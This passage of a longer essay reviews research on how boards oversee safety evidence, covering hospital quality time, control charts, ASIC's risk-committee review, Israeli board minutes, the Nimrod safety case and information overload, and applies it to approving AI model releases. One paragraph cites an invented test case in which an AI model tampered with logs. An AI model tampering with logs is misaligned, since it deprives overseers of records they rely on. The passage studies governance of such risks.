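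Boards can put quality on the agenda without giving it much attention. In Jha and Epstein's survey, 63% of boards had quality on the agenda at every meeting, but far fewer spent at least a fifth of their time on it. In *The universal rule on how much time hospitals should spend on quality* (Becker's Hospital Review), Tejal Gandhi of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, describes boards that spend a couple of hours on other business and then hear a five- or ten-minute report on quality and safety.

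Practice also differs between countries. *Do European hospitals have quality and safety governance systems and structures* found that only about four in ten governing bodies received formal reports on quality, safety and patient satisfaction in 2006. A later survey by Jha and Epstein, cited by Parand and colleagues, found that English boards paid more attention to quality than American ones. The surveys in the table are at least 16 years old, and boards may have changed since. Parand and colleagues noted that the more recent studies in their review reported boards spending more time on safety than the earlier ones did.

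If directors of an AI company spent 73 hours a year in meetings, as directors in NACD's 2015 survey did, and gave a quarter of that time to safety, they would discuss it for only about 18 hours a year, or 100 minutes in each of 11 rounds of meetings. This estimate combines figures from two different kinds of board and excludes time spent reading.

### Where the 25% rule came from

The best-known rule for hospital boards is that they should spend more than 25% of their meeting time on quality and safety. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) promoted it during a campaign to prevent five million incidents of medical harm between December 2006 and December 2008. IHI's *Getting Started Kit* (2008) sets it as a minimum, but elsewhere gives the figure as "25% or more" and as 25%.

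James Conway, a senior vice president at IHI, set out the case that April in *Getting Boards on Board* (Conway, 2008). The paper cites two publications from 2006 as evidence that high-performing hospitals have boards with particular characteristics. These publications are Vaughn and colleagues' survey and a guide for boards by Lockee and colleagues, published by The Governance Institute, which advises hospital boards.

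The 25% figure probably comes from Vaughn and colleagues, who found better results at hospitals whose boards spent more than 25% of their time on quality. This doesn't show that boards become effective at 25%. Jha and Epstein found a similar association using a cut-off of 20%, and a cut-off of 15% or 30% might have shown one too. Identifying a threshold would require comparing results at many levels of board time.

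The supporting research is also less independent than it looks. The Governance Institute funded and ran the survey behind Jiang and colleagues' 2008 paper, according to *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight*, a summary by AHRQ, the American government agency where Jiang worked. Lockee, who wrote the guide that Conway cites, co-authored the 2008 paper. The findings may still be right, but the same small group both advised boards to pay attention to quality and studied whether that attention helped.

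By April 2008, 1,667 organisations had committed to IHI's programme for boards. Conway does not say how many then changed their agendas. Gandhi has since proposed a different standard, that boards spend at least as much time on quality as on finance. The health-system boards in Prybil and colleagues' survey almost met it, spending about two percentage points more of their time on finance than on quality.

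IHI also asked boards to get closer to the primary evidence. Each board was to have clinicians review 20 randomly chosen patient records from the previous month for every type and level of injury. The chief executive was to investigate one serious injury personally, interview the patient, family and staff, and present the case to the board for at least an hour. The board was also to talk with a patient who had been seriously harmed at the hospital, or with a member of the patient's family.

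These steps take little of the directors' time, because clinicians read the records and the chief executive does the interviews. They also give the people who usually write board papers less control over what directors see, because the records are chosen at random. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement considered the record review and the case study the most powerful ways it knew to win commitment from senior leaders, but it based this on experience, and the guide doesn't cite a trial of either. An AI company could adapt the record review by having specialists examine a random sample of model transcripts for the board, although 20 transcripts would probably miss a behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1% of runs.

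### Does the extra time help patients?

Only two of the surveys in Parand and colleagues' review compared the share of time a board spent on quality with a measure of care. Vaughn and colleagues used an index of deaths, illness and medical complications, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Jha and Epstein measured whether staff followed 19 recommended practices for treating three conditions, not whether patients recovered. They found that boards of hospitals that performed well on this measure were more likely to spend at least 20% of their time on quality.

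In a second paper, published in 2009, Jiang and colleagues compared other board practices with outcomes at 490 hospitals. Hospitals with a board committee that oversees quality of care gave recommended treatment 83.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% at hospitals without one. Their risk-adjusted death score was also better (6.2 against 7.9, where lower is better). The gap in the death score was slightly larger between hospitals whose boards had a specific agenda item on quality and hospitals whose boards did not (6.5 against 8.6).

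But several practices that sound just as useful made no significant difference, including educating board members about quality and telling the board what the hospital had done after patients were harmed. That last result is some evidence against the assumption that giving a board more safety information protects people.

There are good reasons to doubt that the time boards spent on safety caused the better results. Competent managers could produce both good care and good board agendas without either affecting the other. A shortage of money could also worsen care while leading the board to talk mostly about the budget. Parand and colleagues found that only one of the quantitative studies reported controlling appropriately for other explanations like these.

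A survey taken at a single moment could also be biased in the other direction, because a board might spend more time on safety after patients had recently been harmed. The extra time would then look useless or even harmful, though it might be helping.

All but one of the 19 studies took their measurements at a single point in time. The exception studied middle managers at one Australian hospital, so none of the board studies followed hospitals to see whether care improved after the board changed its habits.

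Respondents were also describing their own organisations, and often their own work, so they may have overstated their answers, as directors may when estimating their own hours. In the Canadian survey, 55% of chairs rated their boards very or extremely effective at overseeing quality and safety, although only 43% of boards discussed the subject at every meeting. If chairs of good hospitals are more aware than others that a board ought to care about quality, they may report more attention to it, which could produce some of the association.

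Parand and colleagues list six articles in which managers' involvement seemed to benefit quality and safety, and six in which it had little or no effect, or a negative one. Three articles appear on both lists because they tested several practices and got mixed results. When researchers test many practices, a few can appear to work by chance.

Some later research concludes more than its evidence supports. *Is having quality as an item on the executive board agenda* linked having quality on the board's agenda in European hospitals to the use of quality management systems, and concluded that boards "can make a difference". But hospitals that take quality seriously would be expected to do both. The use of a management system is also only indirect evidence of what happens to patients.

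Board attention may still help a little. Boards approve budgets and set chief executives' pay, so managers have reason to prepare for the questions they expect. Conway describes a committee meeting at a Texas hospital group where managers presented a plan to prevent a safety problem from recurring. A board member who was not a clinician objected that the plan wouldn't be reliable enough and pressed for a better one. Objections like this could protect patients, but the surveys can't show how often they happen.

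A stronger study would assign boards at random. Researchers could recruit a few hundred hospitals and ask half of the boards to spend at least a quarter of each meeting on quality for two years. They would time the discussions from recordings rather than rely on the chair's estimate, and count infections and deaths from patient records before, during and after the trial. They would also need to record what the boards stopped discussing to make time for safety.

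Such a trial would be expensive, because any effect of board time on patients is probably small and detecting it would take many hospitals. It would be cheaper to study changes in the rules. When Conway was writing, for example, both houses of New Jersey's legislature had passed a bill requiring new hospital board members to take a day of training that included quality. Researchers could compare patient outcomes in New Jersey and neighbouring states before and after such a law, although this would test the effect of training, not of board time.

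### Most safety reports stop at the committee

Surveys about the full board can also miss safety work done in committees. Brown (2019), in *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, studied eight Australian public hospitals by reading a year of board and committee papers from each, interviewing 39 people in total and observing one quality committee meeting per hospital. Directors saw detailed reports mainly in the quality committee. At seven of the eight hospitals, regular incident reports went to this committee and not to the full board. The same was true of reviews of serious clinical incidents at six hospitals.

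The committee meetings Brown observed lasted 50 minutes to two hours. Brown did not observe the full boards, so the study doesn't show how much they discussed what their committees passed on. But a director who was not on the committee would normally have seen a dashboard (a short table of selected measures) and few of the reports behind it. One hospital dealt with this by having all its board members attend the committee.

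The hospitals also differed widely in how much they gave their boards of the patient survey report, which each state sent to its hospitals in an identical format. Five of the eight gave the whole report to the board or its committee, and four of those added a briefing on the main problems and what staff were doing about them. Two gave only one or more figures from it, which the government also used to judge performance. The eighth gave its board nothing from the report and was still considering how to use it. Directors at these last three hospitals would have had no way of knowing what the other boards were reading.

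Habit and outside targets explain some of these choices. At five hospitals, 45% to 94% of the dashboard measures came from agreements with the state government. One chief executive told Brown that the hospital was presenting "what has historically been presented" and had never discussed what else the board might want to see. An AI company could easily do the same by reporting only the tests its published framework requires, but no comparable study is available to show whether AI companies do this.

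Longer reports don't necessarily help boards understand how safe their hospitals are. Conway found that a board report on quality could contain several hundred measures but no measure of the hospital's overall safety. Board members across the United States complained of too much information, yet they didn't really know how many patients their hospitals seriously injured each month.

A board can also rely too much on outside checks. According to *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*, the failures of care at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, raised concerns that boards were depending on external audit and verification and neglecting wider questions about patient care. The directors of an AI company could make a similar mistake if they treated an outside evaluator's report as a substitute for asking their own questions.

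### Most charts don't show the role of chance

Even when safety data reaches the full board, the way it is presented can make it hard to interpret. The numbers of infections, falls and deaths vary from month to month even if care stays the same. A director who sees a rise needs to know whether it is larger than this normal variation.

A control chart has two extra lines, one above the average and one below it, to show which points deserve investigation. Analysts often place the lines three standard deviations from the average, a distance that random variation would exceed only about three times in a thousand. Points between the lines are probably due to chance.

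*Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined board papers from 30 randomly selected English hospital trusts, dated between May 2013 and April 2014. The papers had a median length of 148 pages and ranged from 53 to 456. They contained 589 charts about quality and safety, of which 88 (15%) gave any indication of the role of chance. The study's abstract gives a figure of 6% because it divides by all 1,488 charts, including those on subjects such as finance and staffing, which the researchers did not check for indications of chance.

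Thirteen of the 30 papers had no chart that showed the role of chance. The other 17 had 72 control charts between them, but only six of these charts were labelled with where the analysts had set the control limits. On the other 66, readers could not tell how unusual a point outside the limits was.

Boards can mistake ordinary variation for a real change. A hospital's line chart of readmitted patients had an obvious peak in December, which might have led a director to call for an investigation. When Schmidtke and colleagues redrew it as a control chart, the peak fell within the range of ordinary variation, and an unusually low figure in May stood out more. A quality manager in Brown's study said that measures on red, amber and green dashboards would turn red after an ordinary fluctuation, and the board would react with alarm.

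Some English hospitals have since received training in control charts. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) compared ten hospitals that took the training with ten similar ones that did not. Board members' sessions lasted about 90 minutes. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals' board papers, and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others'. After adjusting for the starting levels, the researchers estimated that trained hospitals used control charts nine times as much as untrained ones.

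The 40 papers in the same study contained 6,287 charts. One hospital's board received 1,330 of them in two papers, and none of those was a control chart.

A randomised trial then did not confirm that the training worked. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, assigned hospitals to immediate training or a waiting list, and 15 took part. The share of quality and safety charts that were control charts rose by 30 percentage points in the trained group and by 29 in the waiting group. After adjustment, the trained group was 9 points ahead, but the uncertainty range was from 34 points behind to 52 ahead. The researchers suggest that a national campaign had already spread the method to hospitals on the waiting list.

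Three of the eight hospitals on the waiting list had no quality charts in their first paper, and the analysis counted them as 0%. Those three account for about 21 points of the 29-point rise in the group's average, which means much of it came from hospitals starting to include charts rather than improving the ones they had.

These two studies are a reason to be cautious about the research on board time. The first used matched hospitals and measurements before and after the training, a stronger design than a one-off survey, and found a large effect. The second assigned hospitals at random and could not detect one. The trial doesn't prove the earlier result wrong, because the hospitals and years differed, but hospitals that volunteer for training may have been about to change anyway.

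Neither study measured whether patients benefited. Schmidtke and colleagues cite two other randomised trials in which control charts reduced hospital infections and harm from surgery. But in the surgical trial, the charts went to the surgical departments, which also received three days of training and held structured meetings about the results. The people reading the charts could change the treatment themselves, so the benefit may not carry over to a board.

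Test results for AI models vary by chance too. In the invented case of log tampering described earlier, the retest found 2 cases in 2,000 runs, which the report would give as 0.1%. A true rate between about 0.01% and 0.36% could plausibly have produced that result. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 14 cases to 2, but an approver who saw only the 0.1% would not know that the real rate could be more than three times as high.

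## What do approvers do with the risk evidence they are given?

Directors approve almost everything that managers put to them, and the minutes of their meetings seldom record a challenge. The best evidence on how they handle risk papers comes from Australia, where a regulator required seven large financial companies to hand over board documents. The regulator found that the minutes of the companies' board risk committees showed signs of active oversight for only 29% of the items that needed a decision.

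### Seven Australian financial companies

The regulator was the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which acted after a public inquiry, the Financial Services Royal Commission, revealed serious failures in how financial companies were run. ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) covers Australia's four big banks and three other companies. ASIC used its legal powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents, including agendas, papers and minutes from selected meetings, and interviewed 60 directors and executives, who took part voluntarily. Most research on board papers relies on what people say about their reading, but ASIC could compare what directors received with what the minutes recorded.

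The review examined non-financial risk, which covers failures of internal systems, breaches of the law and misconduct by staff. AI model safety seems closer to this kind of risk than to the risk of bad loans, because both are hard to express in numbers. This comparison is an inference, since none of the seven companies was an AI developer.

Risk committee packs averaged 293 pages. This is the mean of six companies' averages, which ranged from 137 to 703, and the longest packs raise it. The median is 224 pages, close to the average for board packs generally. Each committee received 10 to 43 separate papers for a typical meeting.

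One chair, who had been trying to shorten the packs, told ASIC that directors had recently received 900 pages for a round of committee and full board meetings. The chair thought 130 pages could have explained the issues. ASIC objected only to unnecessary length, so it did not think a page limit would solve the problem. But papers often far exceeded the companies' own guidance on length, and ASIC took this as a sign that chairs were not paying enough attention to what managers sent them.

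The order of the material also made important risks hard to find. At one company, the chief risk officer's report mostly put risks rated green before those over the limit. Other reports put key information in appendices. The chief risk officer's main report, which was supposed to highlight what mattered, ranged from 4 pages at one company to 42 at another.

The committees sat for roughly 10 to 37 hours a year in 2017 and 2018, averaging 20. They met between four and 12 times a year. A committee that met eight times, for 20 hours in total, and received a pack of average length each time would have about 30 seconds of meeting time per page.

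Committee chairs estimated that they needed far more time than that, between five and 12 days a month, for their combined roles as director and committee chair. At eight hours a day, this comes to between 480 and about 1,150 hours a year, well above the middle estimate of 310 hours given earlier for a committee chair. The chairs were estimating their own hours, and the Royal Commission made 2018 unusually busy. Even so, 310 hours may be too low for the chair of a risk committee at a large company under public pressure, which could describe a frontier AI developer.

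### What ASIC counted as oversight

ASIC treated any of five actions by directors as a sign of active oversight: asking managers a question, requesting more information or further work, asking for changes to a proposal, rejecting it, or pushing managers to fix a failure. Although a single question was enough, about seven in ten decisions showed no sign of oversight in the minutes.

The share was slightly higher, at 32%, for items that did not need a decision. ASIC counted 317 specific challenges on those items and only 38 on decisions, so most of the committees' recorded challenges concerned things they were not asked to approve. However, directors were more likely to demand further work or changes, rather than just ask a question, when an item needed a decision.

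These percentages are hard to interpret because the minutes may omit searching questions that directors asked. ASIC described the minutes as often "brief and formulaic", and generally could not judge the quality of directors' oversight from them. Six of the seven committees also held closed sessions, usually without managers, where directors could speak more freely. Two of the six kept no minutes of these sessions, two kept minutes of only some of them, and none recorded enough detail.

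Kiel Advisory Group observed eight board and committee meetings for *Influence of Board Mindsets and Behaviours on Effective Non-Financial Risk Oversight*, a separate study commissioned by ASIC. Directors challenged managers quite often, but it was less clear how far they tested the assumptions behind a proposal. The 29% figure therefore probably understates how often directors ask questions, though it may be closer to the truth for questions that could change a decision.

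The bias could also run the other way. ASIC suggested that companies had made a conscious effort in 2018 to record challenges on non-financial risk. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *Non-financial risk and the influence board mindsets and behaviours*, called the review costly for the companies and its report "relatively anodyne", given that all seven had already faced intense public scrutiny.

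ASIC's most worrying finding concerns risk limits, and it depends less on how well anyone kept minutes. Each company had a risk appetite statement, in which the board sets out how much risk the company will accept. At one company, 62% of non-financial risk measures were over the board's limit or approaching it in September 2018, compared with 6% of financial risk measures. One non-financial risk had been over the limit for 30 consecutive months, which ASIC took as a sign that the board had tacitly accepted it.

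Some directors did not understand the limits they were supposed to enforce. At two companies, ASIC met board members who could not explain the measures of compliance risk or who understood them differently from one another. AI developers also set thresholds in advance, such as how much help a model may give someone making a weapon. If their approvers behave like these boards, a clear report that a model has crossed a threshold might not be enough to stop its release.

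The Royal Commission had reached a similar conclusion about the industry. It found that boards too often "did not do enough to seek further or better information" when what they had was clearly deficient (quoted in Shipton, 2019, *Launch of ASIC's report on director and officer oversight of non-financial risk*). It also found that boards made too little use of the information they did have.

### Minutes that record every speaker

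A study of more detailed minutes had similar findings. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examined a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The minutes date from 2007 to 2009 and record what every participant said. They cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 2,459 decisions and updates in total.

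At the average company, directors asked for more information or a further update on 8% of items. They opposed the chief executive, wholly or in part, on 2.5% of decisions. Managers gave them more than one option only 1% of the time.

Companies varied widely around these averages. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) report that directors asked for more information on 1% of items at one company and 21% at another, although all eleven companies operated under the same laws. Across the sample, directors requested information, took an initiative of their own or declined to back the chief executive on 19% of items. ASIC's figure was higher, at 29%, but it included simple questions, so the two results are broadly compatible.

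A low rate of opposition does not prove that directors were passive. They often disagreed during the discussion and then voted with the majority. Managers can also change a plan before the vote if they expect objections.

Sometimes, though, directors gave way. Two of the boards wanted large cuts to their chief executive's proposed annual budget. One insisted on a new budget. The other approved the budget unchanged after the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence.

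These directors may have been less active than most. Ministers appointed them, and they received between $185 and $350 per meeting, so they had little financial reason to work hard. The minutes also left out conversations between meetings.

Neither the Israeli study nor ASIC's review measured whether directors had read their papers. Whether a director asked questions doesn't show whether they had read them. Evidence on whether reading would have changed a decision has to come from individual cases in which investigators or reporters established who had read what.

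### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The aircraft's safety case had been drawn up between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official investigation, and its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

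The safety case involved three organisations, and the investigation's executive summary describes what each did (Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

| Organisation | Role | What it read | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the reports for the first two phases | Its own reports | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
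| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Customer | The reports, but not carefully | Signed off the work, then assessed the outstanding hazards itself |
| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | None of the reports | Signed off the work |

The hazard that probably destroyed Nimrod XV230 was among those BAE Systems had left open and unclassified. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

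Reading the reports carefully would probably have stopped the sign-off. A reader didn't need expertise in fuel systems to notice that a large share of the hazards had no classification. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had finished the job, and the reports were the obvious way to check. Two organisations that were supposed to check BAE's work independently both relied on what BAE told them.

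Reading the evidence might not have saved the aircraft. After signing off BAE Systems' work, the project team went through the outstanding hazards and classed this one as "tolerable", so it had considered the specific danger and still misjudged it. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call", but it did not prompt anyone to correct the mistake.

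*XV230 Chapter 13*, from the same investigation, describes how reorganisation and savings targets also made safety a lower priority at the ministry where the people involved worked. A more careful reader might have sent the reports back, but someone with the expertise and time would still have had to reassess the fire risk.

An AI company could repeat the first mistake if its safety group and an outside evaluator both signed off, each assuming that the other had read the test results. Having both signatures would make each look better supported than it was.

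### The Iraq intelligence estimate

In October 2002, the US Congress voted to authorise war against Iraq. American intelligence agencies had just completed a classified assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, a National Intelligence Estimate of about 90 pages. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond its five-page summary. The figure comes from congressional aides responsible for the classified copies, so it is approximate.

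Legislators could have found time to read the estimate. At 11 to 22 pages an hour, it would have taken four to eight hours, and they had more than a week before the vote. But they had to read it in a secure room, which was less convenient than reading an ordinary briefing paper.

Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, read the estimate and voted against the war. He later wrote that it contained vigorous dissents, including doubts about whether Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme. The government's public version left out most of this disagreement. Graham's case suggests that reading the full text could strengthen someone's doubts, although he also had other reasons for opposing the war.

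There are better reasons to think that wider reading would not have changed the result. The five-page classified summary mentioned the main dissents, so a legislator who read only that could have learned that the State Department's analysts doubted the case for a revived nuclear programme. The full estimate was also wrong on central points. In 2004, the Senate intelligence committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. The estimate was itself a summary of other intelligence, so reading all 90 pages would not have exposed every weakness in its sources.

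The Senate approved the war by 77 to 23. If only six senators read the full text, at least 17 of the 23 opponents decided without it. The opponents needed nearly 30 more votes to win. Reading the text might have persuaded a few senators, but many had political reasons for their vote that had little to do with the details of the intelligence.

### When committees challenge and when they note

Committees that challenge evidence differ from those that merely note it mainly in what happens after someone asks a question. Two of the Israeli boards received nearly identical requests to approve an early retirement plan for a large number of employees. At one company, a director asked about the cost, the chief executive gave a total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost immediately.

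The other board received a detailed breakdown of the costs but also asked which employees would qualify and what kinds of staff would replace them. It approved the plan at the following meeting, after managers had answered. Directors on both boards had asked a sensible question, but only the second board waited for a full answer before approving.

ASIC saw the same contrast. At a single meeting, one board received three requests to approve actions that managers had already taken without the required permission. The board "expressed concern" each time, according to the minutes, but approved all three. Another company required the executives responsible for serious incidents to explain them at board meetings and see the problem through until it was resolved.

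Committees also need to notice what managers have left out. At one Israeli company, the operational figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board, and the directors took many months to agree that they needed a new chief executive. In Kiel Advisory Group's survey, two-thirds of non-executive directors at financial companies agreed that boards find it difficult to identify misconduct risks that are missing from their papers. If managers had to report a fixed list of measures every time, committees would at least see when one was missing.

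Meeting more often may help. ASIC found that committees meeting about once a month discussed a wider range of new problems, while those meeting less often had more repetitive agendas. The evidence on meeting size is mixed. In the Israeli study, disagreement with the chief executive was about 20% more likely with each additional director at a meeting, but some of ASIC's interviewees said that having the whole board present prevented detailed discussion. Companies with more problems may hold more or larger meetings, so neither pattern shows what would happen if a committee changed how often it met or how many directors attended.

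Directors sometimes deliberately hold back from challenging managers. Kiel Advisory Group found that some feared creating a culture of blame in which managers would hide bad news, and others thought they had to trust managers who knew the business better. Tight schedules left little time to think, and polite language helped people avoid following up on uncomfortable subjects.

Someone approving an AI model would probably feel these pressures too, and a release date adds another. The Israeli board could postpone a retirement plan until its next meeting with little consequence. Holding back a finished model for a month while researchers recheck a test could cost the company a lot of money, so the approver would need both the authority and the willingness to delay the release.

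## Does more information lead to better decisions?

More information improves a decision if it is relevant and the reader has time to use it. In experiments, extra facts often fail to improve people's decisions and sometimes make them worse. Studies of boards find that companies do worse when events elsewhere distract their directors. Neither kind of research has tested people reading safety evidence before an approval.

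### The theory of information overload

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. An organisation with a lot of information is therefore short of attention. Simon concluded that a new department or computer system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. A safety team that forwarded every transcript to the approver would not save the approver any attention.

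The psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert (1967) proposed that people's performance follows an upside-down U as they receive more information. It improves up to a peak, then worsens as they experience information overload.

Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles from accounting, marketing and other business fields. A journal published the review a year later as *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004). The definition they call classic is an inequality:

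information processing requirements > information processing capacity

Information overload occurs when a task requires someone to process more information than they can in the time available. It therefore depends on the reader and the deadline as well as on the number of pages.

Eppler and Mengis sort the causes of information overload into five groups: the information itself, the person, the task, the design of the organisation and its information technology. Most of these could affect someone approving a model. Ambiguous or unfamiliar material takes longer to process, and interruptions or parallel projects reduce how much a person can take in. Clear writing is easier to process, so a well-organised 60-page report may be less of a burden than a confusing 40-page one.

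The evidence for the curve is weaker than its fame suggests. In the original experiment, by Streufert and Schroder (1965), groups played a tactical game about invading an island. The researchers counted how many of the players' decisions built on one another, and this number rose and then fell as the players received more information. This count measures how complex a plan is, which doesn't show whether the plan is good. Eppler and Mengis, however, drew the curve with decision accuracy on the vertical axis.

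Iselin (1996) gave a more useful account by separating relevant from irrelevant information. Each relevant item takes some effort to process but reduces uncertainty, though usually by less than the one before. An irrelevant item only takes effort, so even the first one can make a decision worse. If this is right, overload doesn't start at any particular number of pages.

### What the experiments found

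The best-known experiment tested eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from data on each horse's past performance. Slovic described it to investment researchers in 1973, while the study was still under way, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Each handicapper chose the five variables they would most want from a list of 88, then the 10, 20 and 40 they would most want. They then ranked the horses in 40 past races using each of the four sets.

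*Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), a blog post by Big Al, reproduces part of a talk about a study of eight horse-racing handicappers. According to the talk, they were on average as accurate with five variables as with 40. With more information, three got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. They also became less consistent, changing their rankings more when they judged the same race a second time.

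The handicappers chose their most useful variables first, so they had rated the other 35 as less important. Accuracy would stay flat if the first five held most of the predictive information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an expert's short selection can match a long one, but it provides little evidence about cases where someone else makes the selection, as with most board papers. The handicappers also saw the same races at each level of information, and familiarity alone may have made them more confident.

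In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) used the study to warn CIA analysts that extra information tends to raise their confidence without making them more accurate. Later results on confidence are mixed. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) ran three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. But confidence did not change in most of the accounting experiments that measured it, including those by Simnett (1996) and by Hirsch and Volnhals (2012).

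*The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels* (Chewning and Harrell, 1990) is the standard reference in accounting. Chewning and Harrell gave 84 accountants and accounting students between four and eight financial ratios about a company and asked how likely the company was to get into financial distress. They used each person's answers to work out statistically how many ratios had influenced the judgement. One group used fewer ratios when they had eight than when they had six, apparently without realising it. The others used more ratios each time they received more.

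Popular accounts overstate this finding. Wylie Communications' *People perform better when they're not drowning in data* (2023) reports that the accountants predicted the right outcome more often with six ratios, but the companies were hypothetical and had no outcome to predict. Chewning and Harrell instead relied on indirect signs of quality, such as how much participants agreed with one another. They also grouped participants by how many ratios they used. Some people's usage would have dipped at eight ratios by chance, so part of the decline in the first group may come from the sorting.

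O'Reilly (1980) studied workers in aviation and in a welfare agency, and found that those who felt they had too much information were more satisfied but performed worse than those who felt they had too little. This suggests that an approver's satisfaction with a board pack is a poor measure of whether the pack helped. It doesn't show that the information caused the poor performance, since people who struggle with a job may feel overloaded by an ordinary amount.

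Direct replications of these experiments are hard to find. The closest thing to an overall test is a meta-analysis, *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality* (Hwang and Lin, 1999), which combined 31 experiments from 18 studies of bankruptcy prediction. Accuracy tended to fall when people received either more kinds of information or more repetition of the same kind.

Some experiments found that more information helped. In Casey (1980), bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies better when they had balance sheets and income statements as well as ratios, though adding the notes to the accounts brought no further improvement. Abdel-Khalik (1973) found that more detailed accounts made some predictions more accurate. Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) nevertheless listed Abdel-Khalik's paper among the evidence that information overload makes decisions worse, so the literature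 can look more unanimous than it is.

A more recent experiment is closer to the decision to release a model that has done badly in tests. Roetzel and colleagues (2020) studied people who had received bad news about a project they were backing. More information made them less likely to persist with it up to a point, after which it made them more likely to persist.

People are also bad at noticing when they have too much information to process. Participants in Hirsch and Volnhals's study felt more overloaded as the information increased from too little to the best amount, but felt no worse when it increased further. An approver who sincerely reports having coped with 600 pages may therefore still have been overloaded.

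Groups may cope with more information better than individuals do. Stocks and Harrell (1995) found that groups used more of the information as the amount increased, while people working alone did not. This favours boards, as long as the directors have read the same evidence and discuss it.

### The argument that boards are built to fail as monitors

Steven Boivie, Michael Bednar and colleagues make the opposite case about boards in *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016). They treat a board as a group that must obtain information, process it and share it among its members, and look for obstacles to each step. Their article for practitioners in FM Magazine, *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*, reports that they examined almost 300 studies and identified ten barriers.

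Some barriers concern individual directors, who have other jobs and depend on managers for most of what they know. Others concern the board or the company. A larger board has more people to do the reading, but its members find it harder to share what they know, and a more complex company gives them more to understand. IEDP's *Barriers to Corporate Governance* stresses that board failures mostly come from structural barriers like these and seldom from a lack of motivation or competence. In Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, Ruth Aguilera says she and her co-authors do not believe boards are "naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent".

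If they are right, appointing more diligent directors would not help much. Boivie would still rely on a board to give strategic advice and to dismiss the chief executive of a company that is doing very badly. He says in Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016) that protecting consumers and employees is more a job for legislation and government, because boards are only required to consider shareholders. For AI, this would mean not relying on a company's board as the main protection for the public.

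The argument is persuasive about continuous supervision. Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, summarises it as a case against the idea that boards can monitor the daily operations of a large company. Approving a model is a narrower job, a single decision on a known date, and a board that can't follow everything may still manage it. The evidence on board size is also less clear than the theory. In the Israeli minutes described earlier, directors were more likely to disagree with the chief executive when more of them attended.

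### What happens when directors are distracted

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether directors' time matters by comparing directors who hold many board seats with those who hold few, and the results conflict. Talented directors get more invitations, so a busy director may be more useful to a company despite having less time for it. A better test would use an outside event that takes up a director's time without changing the director's ability.

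*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) uses the deaths of directors to study what happens when other directors become busier. When a director of company A dies, the surviving members of the same committee have to take over some of the work. Any of them who also sit on the board of company B then have less time for B, although nothing else at B has changed. The paper compares companies like B with others that shared a director with A, but whose shared director had not served on a committee with the person who died.

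They found 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 other companies. After a sudden death, share prices at companies like B fell by 1.55% on average. Prices at the comparison companies did not change significantly, and the gap between the two groups was 1.74 percentage points. The gap was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee, which is probably the most time-consuming committee. The deaths of 189 chief executives, which also create work for the surviving directors, produced a similar result.

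A fall in the share price shows only that investors expected harm. But Falato and colleagues also found that the affected companies' reported earnings became less reliable and their chief executives took more for themselves, which suggests that the boards were supervising less closely.

*How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) used a much wider range of distractions. Some were personal, such as a serious illness or a major award. Others were events at another company where the person was a director, such as a merger, a misconduct investigation or a fall in the share price. A director counted as distracted if such events covered at least half of the company's financial year, or a quarter of it for an illness or injury.

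By this measure, about 22% of independent directors at large and medium-sized American companies were distracted in a typical year between 2000 and 2013. Only 2.4% of all independent directors missed more than a quarter of their board meetings, and being distracted raised the chance of missing that many by 1.2 percentage points. Distracted directors were also more likely to leave the board within two years.

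When the share of a company's directors who were distracted rose by one standard deviation, its return on assets fell by 2.9% relative to the median. Its market value also fell, and its acquisitions became less profitable. The quality of its accounts suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, which is responsible for checking the accounts. Distractions to outside directors with ties to the company had no significant effect.

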